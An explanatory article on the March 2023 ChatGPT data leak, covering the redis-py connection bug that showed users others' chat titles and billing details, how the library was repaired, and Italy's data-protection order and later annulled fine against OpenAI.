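# The March 2023 ChatGPT data leak: the Redis bug, what it exposed and the Italian case that followed

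## What happened on 20 March 2023, and whose data was exposed?

On Monday 20 March 2023, a fault in redis-py, an open-source software library, caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. The same fault may have revealed the names, addresses and partial card details of some subscribers. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, took the service offline that day and published an explanation on Friday 24 March. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation after press reports of the leak, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It fined OpenAI in 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026.

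OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the leak, on 30 November 2022, as a free research preview. Users typed a question or an instruction on a web page, and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, wrote the reply. Help Net Security's *A bug revealed ChatGPT users’ chat history, personal and billing data* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The left side of the page listed the user's past conversations, each under a short title that ChatGPT generated, so that the user could return to them.

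OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, on 1 February 2023 at $20 a month. It told Italian officials that it did so to get round crashes caused by heavy use, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision on the case by the Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. In March 2023 Plus subscribers also got GPT-4, a newer model than the one behind the free service. Subscribers paid by card, so OpenAI's systems handled their billing details.

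OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store that saves a server from querying its main database for every request. On 20 March, the server sometimes received one user's data from the cache in response to another user's request.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads, by accident or attack, to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of such data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), enforces the GDPR there.

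### The day, in Pacific time

At 1 a.m. California time, OpenAI inadvertently made a change to its server that caused a spike in cancelled requests to the cache, according to the company's report on the incident. The Garante says a user first reported the problem at 7:50 a.m., nearly seven hours later, and that no outside attack was involved.

Truly (2023) reported in *ChatGPT was down nearly all day, chat history still in progress* that the monitoring service Downdetector picked up problems at around 1 a.m., which eased within a couple of hours, and a much larger outage from 8 a.m. The early complaints may well have been about ordinary error messages, since OpenAI said the fault usually made a request fail and only sometimes returned another person's data.

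OpenAI posted its first public notice at 9:41 a.m., mentioning only an issue with "the ChatGPT web experience". The exposure ended at 10 a.m., two hours and ten minutes after the first report from a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), an entry on the company's status page, records the rest of the day in UTC, seven hours ahead of the Pacific times used here. By 11:58 a.m. OpenAI had identified a root cause. At 1:12 p.m. it was rolling out a fix gradually, as capacity allowed, and at 2:14 p.m. it said the service was back, but without conversation history. Everyone had access again by 7:54 p.m. OpenAI did not mention in any of the day's eight notices that users had seen other people's data.

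OpenAI almost certainly shut ChatGPT down on Monday morning, though its postmortem gives no exact time and press accounts differ. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023), which drew on an OpenAI spokesperson, gives that time, and it matches the status page. BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* (2023) reports that the company briefly disabled the chatbot late on Monday, and Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* dates the shutdown to Tuesday. Engadget's figure of nearly ten hours offline, however, fits a shutdown at about 10 a.m. and a full return at 7:54 p.m.

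Conversation history took longer to return. On Wednesday 22 March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "a small percentage of users" had been able to see the titles of other people's conversations, that a fix was out, and that "we feel awful about this". ARY News' *ChatGPT founder breaks silence after bug hits users worldwide* (2023), a Reuters report, adds that because of the fix, users would not get back their history from between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. on 20 March. Staff at one technology site noticed that for a while the feature worked for some people and not for others, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT bug reveals chat histories to other users*.

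Until Friday 24 March, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged only the exposure of chat titles. That day it published a postmortem disclosing that billing data had also been exposed, and it emailed the affected subscribers. It had notified the Irish data protection authority the day before.

### What other people could see

OpenAI's postmortem describes three places where one user's data could turn up in front of another.

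| Where the data appeared | What another person might have seen |
|---|---|
| Conversation history in the sidebar | Titles of another active user's conversations; possibly the first message of a newly created conversation, if both users were active at around the same time |
| Subscription confirmation emails that went to the wrong subscriber | Card type; last four digits of the card number |
| The "Manage my subscription" page in ChatGPT | First and last name; email address; payment address; card type; last four digits of the card number; card expiry date |

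OpenAI states that full card numbers were not exposed at any time.

The conversation titles are the best documented part of the exposed data, because people who saw them posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter. The BBC reported that one Reddit user's list included "Chinese Socialism Development". Even a title that short reveals what someone had been asking about. On Monday night OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the substance of other users' conversations had not been visible, but four days later OpenAI disclosed in its postmortem that first messages might have been.

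Billing data was exposed only if a subscriber opened a misdirected confirmation email sent between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., or clicked on "My account" and then "Manage my subscription" during the same nine hours. The subscription page was the more serious exposure because it linked a name to an address and a card. OpenAI seems to have corrected its list of the data exposed on that page after publishing its postmortem. CMSWire's *ChatGPT suffers first data breach exposes personal information* quotes a version that omits the card type. The current version includes it, as does the email to affected subscribers that Help Net Security quotes.

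The payment form may also have exposed strangers' details. According to Hackread's *ChatGPT Bug Exposed Payment Details of Paid Users*, people who tried to subscribe to Plus that Monday found random users' email addresses in the form. Misdirected data from the cache could explain this, but OpenAI's postmortem does not mention the payment form.

The leak may not have been confined to the morning of 20 March. OpenAI wrote that before then, a small number of confirmation emails might have gone to the wrong address and the subscription page might have shown the wrong person's details. It had not confirmed any such case, and it did not say how far back it had been able to look.

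### Titles or whole chats?

The Garante's description of the leak is broader than OpenAI's. In its 2024 decision, the Garante wrote that some users' chats and registration data had been visible to other users. It also wrote that the system had duplicated certain pairs of prompts and replies and sent them into the queues of different users. If that is literally correct, a stranger could have read the exchange itself and known whose it was. According to OpenAI, names and email addresses appeared on the subscription page and had no link to the conversation titles.

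Reports from the day support OpenAI's account. MobileSyrup (2023) reproduces a 20 March tweet by Jordan Wheeler, a user who could see the titles of another person's recent conversations but not their contents. The BBC mentions "conversations in Mandarin" in the Reddit screenshot, but these were probably titles, since the screenshot showed a history list. The Garante cites no instance of anyone reading a stranger's conversation, and in the introduction to the same decision it refers to titles, following the press.

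"Chats" may therefore just be loose wording. But the Garante had filings from OpenAI that the public has not seen, and it redacted part of the technical passage before publication. The public evidence shows that titles leaked and that some opening messages may have. It includes no case of a full conversation reaching the wrong person, but it doesn't rule that out.

### What the 1.2% counts

OpenAI wrote that 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in the nine-hour window that morning may have had billing details shown to somebody else. Most reports repeated this figure, but some, including Engadget's, incorrectly gave it as a share of all Plus subscribers.

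The figure also includes people whose details *may* have been visible. OpenAI believed that the number whose data someone else actually saw was "extremely low", which is plausible because a second person had to open an email or a particular page. It also told subscribers by email that it had no evidence of more than one other user viewing any customer's information. How reassuring that is depends on how good the logs were, and OpenAI afterwards improved its logging so that it could tell when the fault was occurring.

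The 1.2% figure covers the billing data, not the leak of conversation titles. For the titles, Altman said only that a "small percentage of users" was involved, and nothing in OpenAI's account limits that leak to paying customers. The Garante nevertheless described the whole incident as affecting a small percentage of paying users and not ChatGPT users in general, which is true of the billing data but not established for the titles.

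OpenAI's postmortem gives no worldwide total for either group. Two national counts exist for the billing data: 440 people in Italy and 687 in South Korea. The South Korean count comes from Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, a report on the findings of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission gives the window as 5 p.m. on 20 March to 2 a.m. on 21 March, the same nine hours in Korean time.

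The two counts add up to 1,127 people. If both cover the same group as OpenAI's 1.2%, at least about 94,000 Plus subscribers were active in the window (1,127 divided by 0.012). This is a minimum because the counts leave out every other country, including the United States.

### OpenAI's apology and repairs

OpenAI's postmortem of 24 March is still the fullest public account of the leak, and most of what is known about the leak's extent comes from the company itself. OpenAI apologised to its users and "the entire ChatGPT community", and conceded that it "fell short" of its commitment to protect their privacy. It also said it was confident that there was no ongoing risk to users' data.

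OpenAI had sent the maintainers of the library a patch as soon as it identified the bug, and it listed six further steps:

- It tested the fix to the underlying bug extensively.
- It added redundant checks that the data coming back from the cache matches the user who asked for it.
- It searched its logs by program to make sure that messages were available only to the right user.
- It combined several sources of data to identify the affected users and notify them.
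- It improved its logging, to detect the fault and confirm that it had stopped.
- It made its cache sturdier and larger, so that connection errors would be less likely under extreme load.

The check on cached data matters most for the future because it compares the owner of the data with the person requesting it, so it can catch a mix-up whatever the cause. The patch removes only one bug from one library. Before 20 March, OpenAI's server had no such check that could stop these errors. After meetings with technical experts, the South Korean commission nevertheless concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected. It fined OpenAI 3.6 million won only for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of learning of it.

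## How did one user's data reach another user?

OpenAI's cache ran on Redis, an open-source data store, and the company's Python server used the redis-py library to communicate with Redis. On 20 March, redis-py sometimes gave the server the reply to an earlier request made for another user. OpenAI's postmortem describes the main steps in this failure, and public discussions among redis-py's developers explain most of the rest.

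### One reply behind

Opening a new connection to Redis for every request would waste time, so redis-py keeps a pool of open connections. The server takes a connection from the pool, uses it for one request and puts it back. The next request on that connection may be for a different user.

redis-py matches replies to commands only by order, because an ordinary Redis reply doesn't identify the command it answers. It treats the first reply on a connection as the answer to the first command, the second as the answer to the second, and so on. This works as long as the program reads every reply.

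OpenAI's server used Asyncio, Python's system for letting one program handle many waiting tasks at once. A program can cancel any of these tasks midway, for example because a time limit has run out. Cancelling does harm if it happens after redis-py has sent a command and before it has read the reply:

1. The server takes a connection from the pool and sends a command for one user.
2. The server cancels the task before redis-py has read the reply.
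3. The connection goes back into the pool, still open. Redis answers the command anyway, and the reply waits there unread.
4. The server takes the same connection for another user and sends a second command.
5. redis-py reads the first reply it finds, which answers the first user's command.

The reply meant for the second user is now unread, and the third request on the connection will receive it. The connection stays one reply behind until something closes it, so a single canceled request can misdirect a series of replies.

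Most of these mix-ups only caused an error, according to OpenAI. Each command has an expected type of reply, and redis-py usually fails when it tries to convert a reply of the wrong type. *Fix handling of CancelledError by async client*, a fix that a developer proposed before the leak, gives an example. A program cancels a ping, a test message to which Redis answers "PONG", and then checks whether an entry exists. It expects a number, receives "PONG" and stops with an error. But if the leftover reply has the expected type, redis-py accepts it.

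### A worked example

redis-py's developers keep its code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change (a "pull request"). In issue 2624, drago-balto, in *Off by 1*, published a short script that reproduces the fault in version 4.5.1.

The script stored "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar. It then asked for foo and cancelled the request after one millisecond. Redis was running in the cloud, where a reply typically took more than five milliseconds, so the cancellation came before the reply. The script then sent three more commands over the same connection.

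| Command | Correct result | Actual result | Reply that redis-py had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bar | "bar" | "foo" | The reply to the cancelled read of foo |
| Ping | True | False | The reply to the read of bar |
| Read foo | "foo" | "PONG" | The reply to the ping |

redis-py turns the reply to a ping into True if it is "PONG" and into False if it is anything else. Here it found "bar", so the result was False. A read accepts any text, so "foo" and "PONG" both passed as stored data. All three results were wrong, and none of the three commands produced an error.

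Suppose Anna opens ChatGPT. The server requests her conversation titles from the cache but cancels the request before the reply arrives. Ben opens ChatGPT a moment later, and his request uses the same connection. The server expects a list of titles and gets one, so it shows Ben the titles of Anna's conversations. Ben's own list stays on the connection, and the next user's request receives it. OpenAI has not published the commands its server sent, so the details may have differed, but this example fits its statement that people saw the data of another *active* user, because the leftover reply comes from a request the server made for someone else shortly before.

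The Garante described duplicated prompts and replies, which does not fit this fault. The bug makes redis-py read each reply once but for the wrong request, and these requests are commands to a cache, not questions that people type into ChatGPT. OpenAI's postmortem compares "requests and responses" to two queues. The Garante also wrote of queues, so it may have misread these terms as prompts and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's version is more credible because anyone can reproduce the fault with drago-balto's script, although the Garante's redacted passage might explain the difference.

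### Why the connection stayed open

Closing the connection after a cancellation would have prevented the leak, because any unread reply disappears with it. redis-py had once done exactly that.

In Python, ordinary errors belong to the class Exception. The wider class BaseException also includes signals to stop, such as the one a user sends by pressing Ctrl-C. Since Python 3.8, asyncio cancellations have belonged only to the wider class, so code that catches only Exception does not catch them.

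In redis-py 4.2.2, the asynchronous connection closed after any BaseException. A contributor called kristjanvalur objected in *Connection class disconnects on BaseException* that a program could not put its own time limit on a Redis call and then resume reading on the same connection. The maintainers accepted kristjanvalur's pull request 2104, *Catch Exception and not BaseException in the Connection*, which made the connection close only after an ordinary Exception. After that, a cancelled request left its connection open.

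An engineer writing on the blog selfboot.cn blames this pull request for the fault, and the evidence largely supports that. According to redis-py's changelog, the maintainers reverted it when they finally repaired the library. drago-balto also found that several 4.3 versions, whose code still closed the connection after any BaseException, did not show the fault. But the test ran on Python 3.6, where even the narrower rule would have caught a cancellation, which weakens this evidence.

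The older rule also had a gap. It covered interruptions while redis-py was sending a command or reading a reply, but not between the two. Another developer, Chronial, pointed this out in December 2022 and thought such a case much less likely. OpenAI's postmortem does not give the version of redis-py its server used.

### The dispute of December 2022

The underlying problem was known almost ten years before the leak, when leifkb (2013) warned that an interruption at the wrong moment could put a connection back in the pool "in an inconsistent state". A maintainer fixed it, but Chronial (2019) reported in *Connections are left in an invalid state on interrupt* that version 3.0.0 had accidentally undone the fix, and the maintainers had to fix the problem again.

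The bug came back a third time with pull request 2104. On 10 December 2022, a developer called ikonst opened issue 2499, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*. ikonst's program used gevent instead of Asyncio to run many tasks at once. When a time limit interrupted a task, the next command on the connection could receive the previous command's reply. The discussion soon became a dispute over which part of the software should discard the broken connection.

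kristjanvalur argued that the decision did not belong in the low-level code that manages a single connection, because different programs use connections in different ways. In Redis's publish/subscribe mode, for example, a program waits for messages that may arrive at any time. It may stop waiting, do something else and then resume, and closing the connection could lose messages. kristjanvalur wanted the client, the part of redis-py that takes connections from the pool, to keep broken ones out of it.

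Chronial replied that the higher layers lacked the information to do this. Only the low-level code could detect that an interruption had come in the middle of a command, and after that the connection was unusable. ikonst added that an application using a pool could not identify which connection was broken. An interruption could also leave a command half-sent. If redis-py had sent only "EXI" of "EXISTS foo" when the interruption came, and the next command was "GET bar", Redis would receive "EXIGET bar".

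kristjanvalur's design could have worked if the client had discarded interrupted connections. But pull request 2104 removed the safeguard from the lower layer when the higher one had none to replace it. kristjanvalur accepted that the change had broken something that used to work, and wrote that better tests would probably have caught it.

By 15 December kristjanvalur had proposed a compromise in which redis-py would close the connection after any interruption unless the calling code disabled this behaviour. This would have prevented the mix-up in OpenAI's cache. The maintainers merged a version of it on 8 May 2023, seven weeks after the leak.

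### Warnings before the leak

On 7 February 2023, another report, *Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations* (merunes-goldman, 2023), described the fault in issue 2579 as a delay. After a program cancelled a command that was waiting up to ten seconds for an item to appear in a list, the next command took nine seconds, even though it had nothing to do with that list. Soon afterwards, *Fix handling of CancelledError by async client* proposed a repair and described the fault more exactly: after a cancellation, all later replies on the connection went to the wrong commands. The maintainers did not merge the repair.

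drago-balto's issue 2624 was the clearest report, since its script returned wrong data without an error. selfboot.cn dates it to 17 March, three days before the leak. No second source confirms that date, but drago-balto must have filed the report before the first repair, which was out by 23 March. Nothing in it mentions ChatGPT or suggests that drago-balto worked for OpenAI. According to solvedstack, a site that quotes comments from the discussion, it was only on 24 March, after OpenAI had published its postmortem, that drago-balto confirmed that this was the same bug.

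### Three attempts at a repair

The maintainers released the first fix in version 4.5.3, and in 4.4.3 and 4.3.6 for people on older versions. It used a Python function called shield, which lets an operation finish even if the program cancels the task that started it. That way, redis-py would still read the reply and leave nothing on the connection.

But the repair covered only pipelined commands, which a program sends to Redis in a batch. Single commands, like those in drago-balto's script, remained vulnerable. The accompanying test didn't reveal this because it waited a second before cancelling, and by then redis-py had already read the reply.

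drago-balto demonstrated the gap with a more reliable test in issue 2665, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*. A small relay between the program and Redis delayed all data by 0.1 seconds in each direction, and the program cancelled its request after 0.05 seconds, before the reply could arrive. Version 4.5.3 failed the test. By 26 March the maintainers were using the new issue to track the problem.

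OpenAI wrote on 24 March that the bug "has now been fixed". The public redis-py library still had the bug then, but the statement may have been true of ChatGPT if OpenAI was running its own patched copy.

Version 4.5.4, which redis-py's *Releases* labels a security upgrade, followed on 29 March and shielded single commands as well. This stopped the mix-up, but a program could no longer really cancel a command. According to selfboot.cn, kristjanvalur objected that this could cause a deadlock, in which two operations wait for each other forever, and supplied code to prove it.

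Such a deadlock can arise when a program has only one connection and uses it to wait for an item to appear in an empty list. If the program gives up waiting and tries to add the item itself, shielding keeps the abandoned command running on that connection. The program needs the connection to add the item, but the command will not release it until an item appears in the list.

Version 4.5.5 removed the shielding and adopted kristjanvalur's earlier proposal, under which redis-py closes the connection after a cancellation and opens a new one for the next command. In a test on selfboot.cn, drago-balto's original script returned the correct results with this version ("bar", True and "foo"). Reconnecting takes extra time, though ikonst had described the delay as small.

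### Two entries for one fault

The fault has two entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, because the first repair was incomplete. CVE-2023-28858 is the original entry, and CVE-2023-28859 covers what version 4.5.3 did not fix.

The first has a severity score of 3.7 out of 10 (low), according to releasealert.dev's *redis/redis-py*. The second has a score of 6.5 (medium), according to ecosyste.ms' *redis-py Race Condition due to incomplete fix*. The errors are of the same kind, but the scores differ because the assessors treated an attack as difficult and the loss of confidentiality as limited for the first entry, and the attack as easy and the loss as high for the second, though the attacker would need some access to begin with. Neither score measures the harm that the ChatGPT leak did, which involved no attacker.

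It is unclear which of the two entries describes ChatGPT's case. The first, which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published on 26 March, referred to redis-py "as used in ChatGPT and other products". Four days later, the NVD replaced that wording with a note that reports about ChatGPT had prompted the entry, and pointed readers to the second entry for leaks across Asyncio connections in general. If OpenAI's server was sending single commands, the second entry applies.

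### Was the bug unknown, and only in Redis Cluster?

OpenAI told the Garante in May 2023 that the bug had been "previously unknown". OpenAI's own staff may not have known about it, but redis-py's developers had been discussing it in public for more than three months. The earlier reports described errors, delays and mixed-up replies inside test programs, and none mentioned personal data reaching a stranger. A company that read them would have learned that cancelled requests could damage connections, but would have had to work out the privacy risk itself.

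The bug also affected redis-py's ordinary asynchronous client, which drago-balto's scripts used without a cluster, and ikonst had met the same basic problem without Asyncio. OpenAI's postmortem was therefore wrong about the library when it said the bug appeared only in the asynchronous client for Redis Cluster, a setup that spreads data over several Redis servers. The company may have meant only that the Cluster client was where the bug appeared in its own systems.

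### Who was responsible?

The defect was in redis-py, and without it a cancelled request would not have harmed other users. The maintainers had a detailed report from December 2022 and a workable proposal within days, but they did not adopt the proposal until after the leak. During the dispute, ikonst noted that few people contribute to open-source projects.

OpenAI's change at 1 a.m. greatly increased cancellations, which gave the defect many more chances to occur that morning. At normal rates of cancellation, the defect could be rare and hard to notice. At the transport company Lyft, ikonst had met it on the servers for bikes and scooters, where it took perhaps a day for one connection on one server to break. Staff often just shut down the affected server and moved on. OpenAI has never explained what its change was or why it increased cancellations.

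Even then, the check on cached data that OpenAI added after the leak could have kept a misdirected reply from reaching a user's screen. Of the three causes, OpenAI is most to blame for the lack of this check, because adding one was entirely within its control and required no knowledge of the bug. The South Korean commission judged OpenAI's precautions less harshly.

A company that knew about the bug could avoid it before it was fixed. After investigating the failures, ikonst kept Lyft's servers on a version of redis-py older than 4.4 and added a test to stop colleagues from upgrading by mistake.

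## What part did the leak play in Italy's order against ChatGPT?

News of the leak led the Garante to open an inquiry into ChatGPT, but the leak was not a legal ground for the order that followed. On 30 March 2023 the Garante objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data in general, and it could have raised the same objections even if the leak had not happened.

### The emergency order

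The Garante has a board of four, but its president, Pasquale Stanzione, adopted order no. 112 alone. The authority's internal rules allow this in particularly urgent cases, when there is no time to call a meeting. The board must then ratify the measure at its next meeting, within thirty days, or the measure is void from the start. The board ratified this one on 8 April.

The Garante (2023) issued the order under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets it limit a company's processing of personal data. Processing means almost anything a company does with data, including collecting, storing and using it. OpenAI had to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. It also had twenty days to report what it had done to comply and to respond to the alleged violations. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if it disobeyed the order.

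OpenAI closed access to ChatGPT from Italy on the evening of 31 March and began refunding paying subscribers there, according to VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023). The press called this a ban or a block, and the Garante encouraged this with a press release headlined "Stop to ChatGPT". The Italian jurist Vitalba Azzollini objected in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023) that the Garante had temporarily limited data processing, not blocked the service.

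That is legally correct but made little difference to users. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing the text and account details of the person who typed it, so OpenAI could hardly have obeyed the order and kept serving people in Italy. Closing access also did not address the whole order, which covered people in Italy who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected to train its models. OpenAI still had that data after the closure.

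### The four concerns

The Garante gave four reasons for the order:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, how it used their data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. The GDPR allows processing only on one of six bases, which include consent, a contract with the person and the company's "legitimate interest".
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data about them.
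- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. Children could therefore receive answers unsuitable for them.

The Garante overstated the first concern. OpenAI had a privacy policy, which it had updated on 14 March. It later told the Garante that a pop-up had warned users since ChatGPT's launch that staff might review their conversations. In its 2024 decision the Garante criticised the policy more narrowly, finding that it was available only in English, that new users could not read it before entering their details, and that it did not explain the use of personal data for training.

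OpenAI had a weaker answer on the legal basis, which the Garante treated as more important. It said it relied on its legitimate interest in developing its models, but it did not finish the first draft of the assessment behind this claim until 24 February 2023, almost three months after launching ChatGPT.

### Criticism of the order

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the decision excessive on 2 April, according to Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023). The Garante is independent of the government, so Salvini could not overrule it. In later remarks quoted in Futurism's *AI Italiano*, he said that young people and companies used ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. He also pointed out that none of the other 26 EU countries had done the same.

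In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) likewise questioned whether the measure was effective and proportionate, and saw a lack of European coordination. Whether or not it was wise for Italy to act alone, the GDPR allowed it to, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time and each national authority was responsible for its own territory. In April the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

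Lawyers and researchers also debated the order on an Italian mailing list. One participant pointed out on 2 April that the Garante had given no reasons for the extraordinary urgency. Maurizio Borghi (2023), of the University of Turin, thought the falsehoods ChatGPT produced about people were serious enough to justify an urgent order. Borghi also argued that these falsehoods ruled out legitimate interest as a legal basis, but the Garante did not adopt this view when it set its terms for ChatGPT's return.

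The Garante told its critics that it did not intend to slow the development of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency* (2023). Its practical case for acting quickly was probably strongest on children, since anyone could open an account without giving an age. The lack of information was also a serious problem for people who had never used ChatGPT, because they had little reason to suspect that OpenAI was using their data and so could not object.

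### The nine conditions and ChatGPT's return

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video. In letters of 6 and 7 April, OpenAI promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order. The board began examining these proposals at an extraordinary meeting on 8 April, according to AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023).

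In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the board set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the order, rather than revoke it, once OpenAI had met the first seven. Those seven were due by 30 April. The table groups all nine by subject.

| Subject | What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Information (three conditions) | Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training; show the notice to new users before registration and to existing users when they returned; run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May | Published information on training; put links to its privacy policy on the home, login and registration pages; ran a newspaper campaign without first agreeing the content with the Garante |
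| Legal basis (one condition) | Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| People's rights (three conditions) | Let non-users object to the use of their data, and users too if it chose legitimate interest; correct false information about people, or erase it if correction was technically impossible | Provided forms for objecting and requesting erasure; accepted requests for correction while it continued to research the problem |
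| Children (two conditions) | Introduce an age gate based on the age users declare; submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September | Asked new users for their date of birth; chose an outside company, Yoti, in September to verify ages |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy that day. A spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the Garante's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

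The Garante had ordered an age gate that excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, but OpenAI's age gate admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they declared that a parent had agreed. The Garante still accepted ChatGPT's return. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023), it acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI" and hoped that the company would continue.

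The later conditions caused more trouble. For the information campaign, OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave *La Repubblica* an interview. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante still doubted that the campaign would reach enough people.

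OpenAI first suggested five methods of age verification, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante let the company choose. With Yoti, users could show an identity document or take a selfie that software used to estimate their age.

### Did the leak cause the order?

The best evidence that the leak played a part in the order is the Garante's 2024 decision, in which it wrote that it had opened the inquiry after press reports of the bug on 20 March. The timing fits, since the order came ten days after the leak and six days after OpenAI disclosed that billing data was involved. In *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023) attribute the order to the leak and months of media coverage of ChatGPT.

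The Garante's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the English version of its press release of 31 March, gives the order's findings as the four concerns about information, legal basis, accuracy and age. The leak is not among them, but the release opens with it, so a reader could easily conclude that the Garante had acted against ChatGPT because of the leak.

The order does not mention the leak. Stanzione referred only to "numerous media reports" about how ChatGPT worked, which may have included reports of the leak. He cited five articles of the GDPR, but not Article 32, on the security of processing, or Articles 33 and 34, on reporting breaches. Article 5, which he did cite, includes a general duty to keep data secure, but he cited the article as a whole and described no security failure.

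The four concerns also predate the leak. The Garante later dated the lack of information, legal basis and age checks to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It had also imposed a similar block on TikTok in early 2021 without a leak, and lifted it after the company promised stronger age checks (Il Foglio, 2023).

The leak might still explain the urgency, for which Stanzione gave no reasons. Antonio (2023), another participant in the mailing list discussion, guessed that it did, because the Garante had mentioned the leak in its press release. This is possible, but OpenAI had already announced that the bug was fixed. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, the Garante said that the reasons for urgency would disappear once OpenAI met the conditions due by the end of the month.

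None of the nine conditions concerned the bug, the security of OpenAI's systems or the reporting of breaches. That is only weak evidence that the leak was not the reason for the order, since the Garante had less reason to demand a repair that OpenAI said it had already made. The timing of the inquiry is stronger evidence. On 4 April the Garante asked OpenAI about the leak, how ChatGPT worked, what it told people about their data and how it kept out children under 13. OpenAI replied on 19 May, three weeks after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. If the leak had been the reason for the order, the Garante would probably have wanted that reply before ChatGPT returned.

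The documents therefore support the claim that the leak set off the inquiry, but not that Italy banned ChatGPT because of it. They don't show whether the Garante would have acted that spring without the leak. The Garante's charge over the leak, brought in January 2024, was that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to it.

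## Did OpenAI report the leak to the right authority, and what became of the fine?

OpenAI reported the leak on time, but only to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which in March 2023 had no more responsibility for the company than any other national authority in the EU. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, including €320,000 for not reporting the leak to it. A court in Rome annulled the whole fine in March 2026 because the Garante had lost the power to impose it. The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have told the Garante about the leak.

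### What a company must report, and to whom

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that learns of a personal data breach must notify the competent authority without undue delay, and within 72 hours where possible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 also requires the company to tell the affected people, but only if the risk to them is high.

Article 55 makes each national authority competent in its own country. Under the "one-stop shop" in Article 56, a company with an establishment in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only establishment. A company with its European headquarters in Dublin can therefore report a breach to the DPC alone, even if the breach affects users in all 27 member states. A company without an EU establishment must notify the authority of every country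 where it has affected users.

### Why OpenAI told Ireland

OpenAI notified the DPC on 23 March 2023, within the 72-hour deadline. It gave the number of people potentially affected in the EU, broken down by country, including the 440 in Italy. The DPC asked for more information on 13 April, and OpenAI replied two weeks later. OpenAI did not notify the Garante.

According to the Garante's 2024 decision, OpenAI said in its defence that it was already setting up an Irish subsidiary as its only EU establishment when it discovered the leak. It formed the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March, the day after it notified the DPC. OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would share the notice with the other national authorities, including the Garante. Five further points in this part of the defence are redacted.

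The Garante replied that the one-stop shop did not apply, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. The Irish company did not yet exist on 23 March, and registering it would not have been enough, since an establishment must be a real and lasting operation. The DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. In the Garante's view, OpenAI should have notified the authority in every EU country with affected users.

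The Garante had the better argument. Under Article 33, the company itself must notify and cannot rely on one authority to inform another, though OpenAI's good faith may explain its mistake. OpenAI had already counted the affected people in each country, so sending the same notice to the other authorities would probably have taken little extra work. The Garante did not say whether the DPC had passed the notice on.

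### Did OpenAI's emails admit a high risk?

In its January 2024 charges, the Garante argued that OpenAI had in effect admitted a high risk by emailing the affected subscribers, because Article 34 requires such messages only when the risk is high. OpenAI answered that it had not considered the risk high and had written to users voluntarily.

The Garante's inference was weak. A company may tell its users more than the law requires, and it would have a reason to tell them less if regulators treated every such email as an admission. The Garante did not repeat the argument in its November 2024 findings, which recorded OpenAI's assessment that the risk was low and did not dispute it.

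The disagreement did not affect the charge, because a company must notify an authority even when the risk is not high. OpenAI would have been exempt only if the leak was unlikely to pose any risk, and it did not argue this in the published part of its defence.

### How the Garante calculated the fine

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The fine was about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of just over $1 billion.

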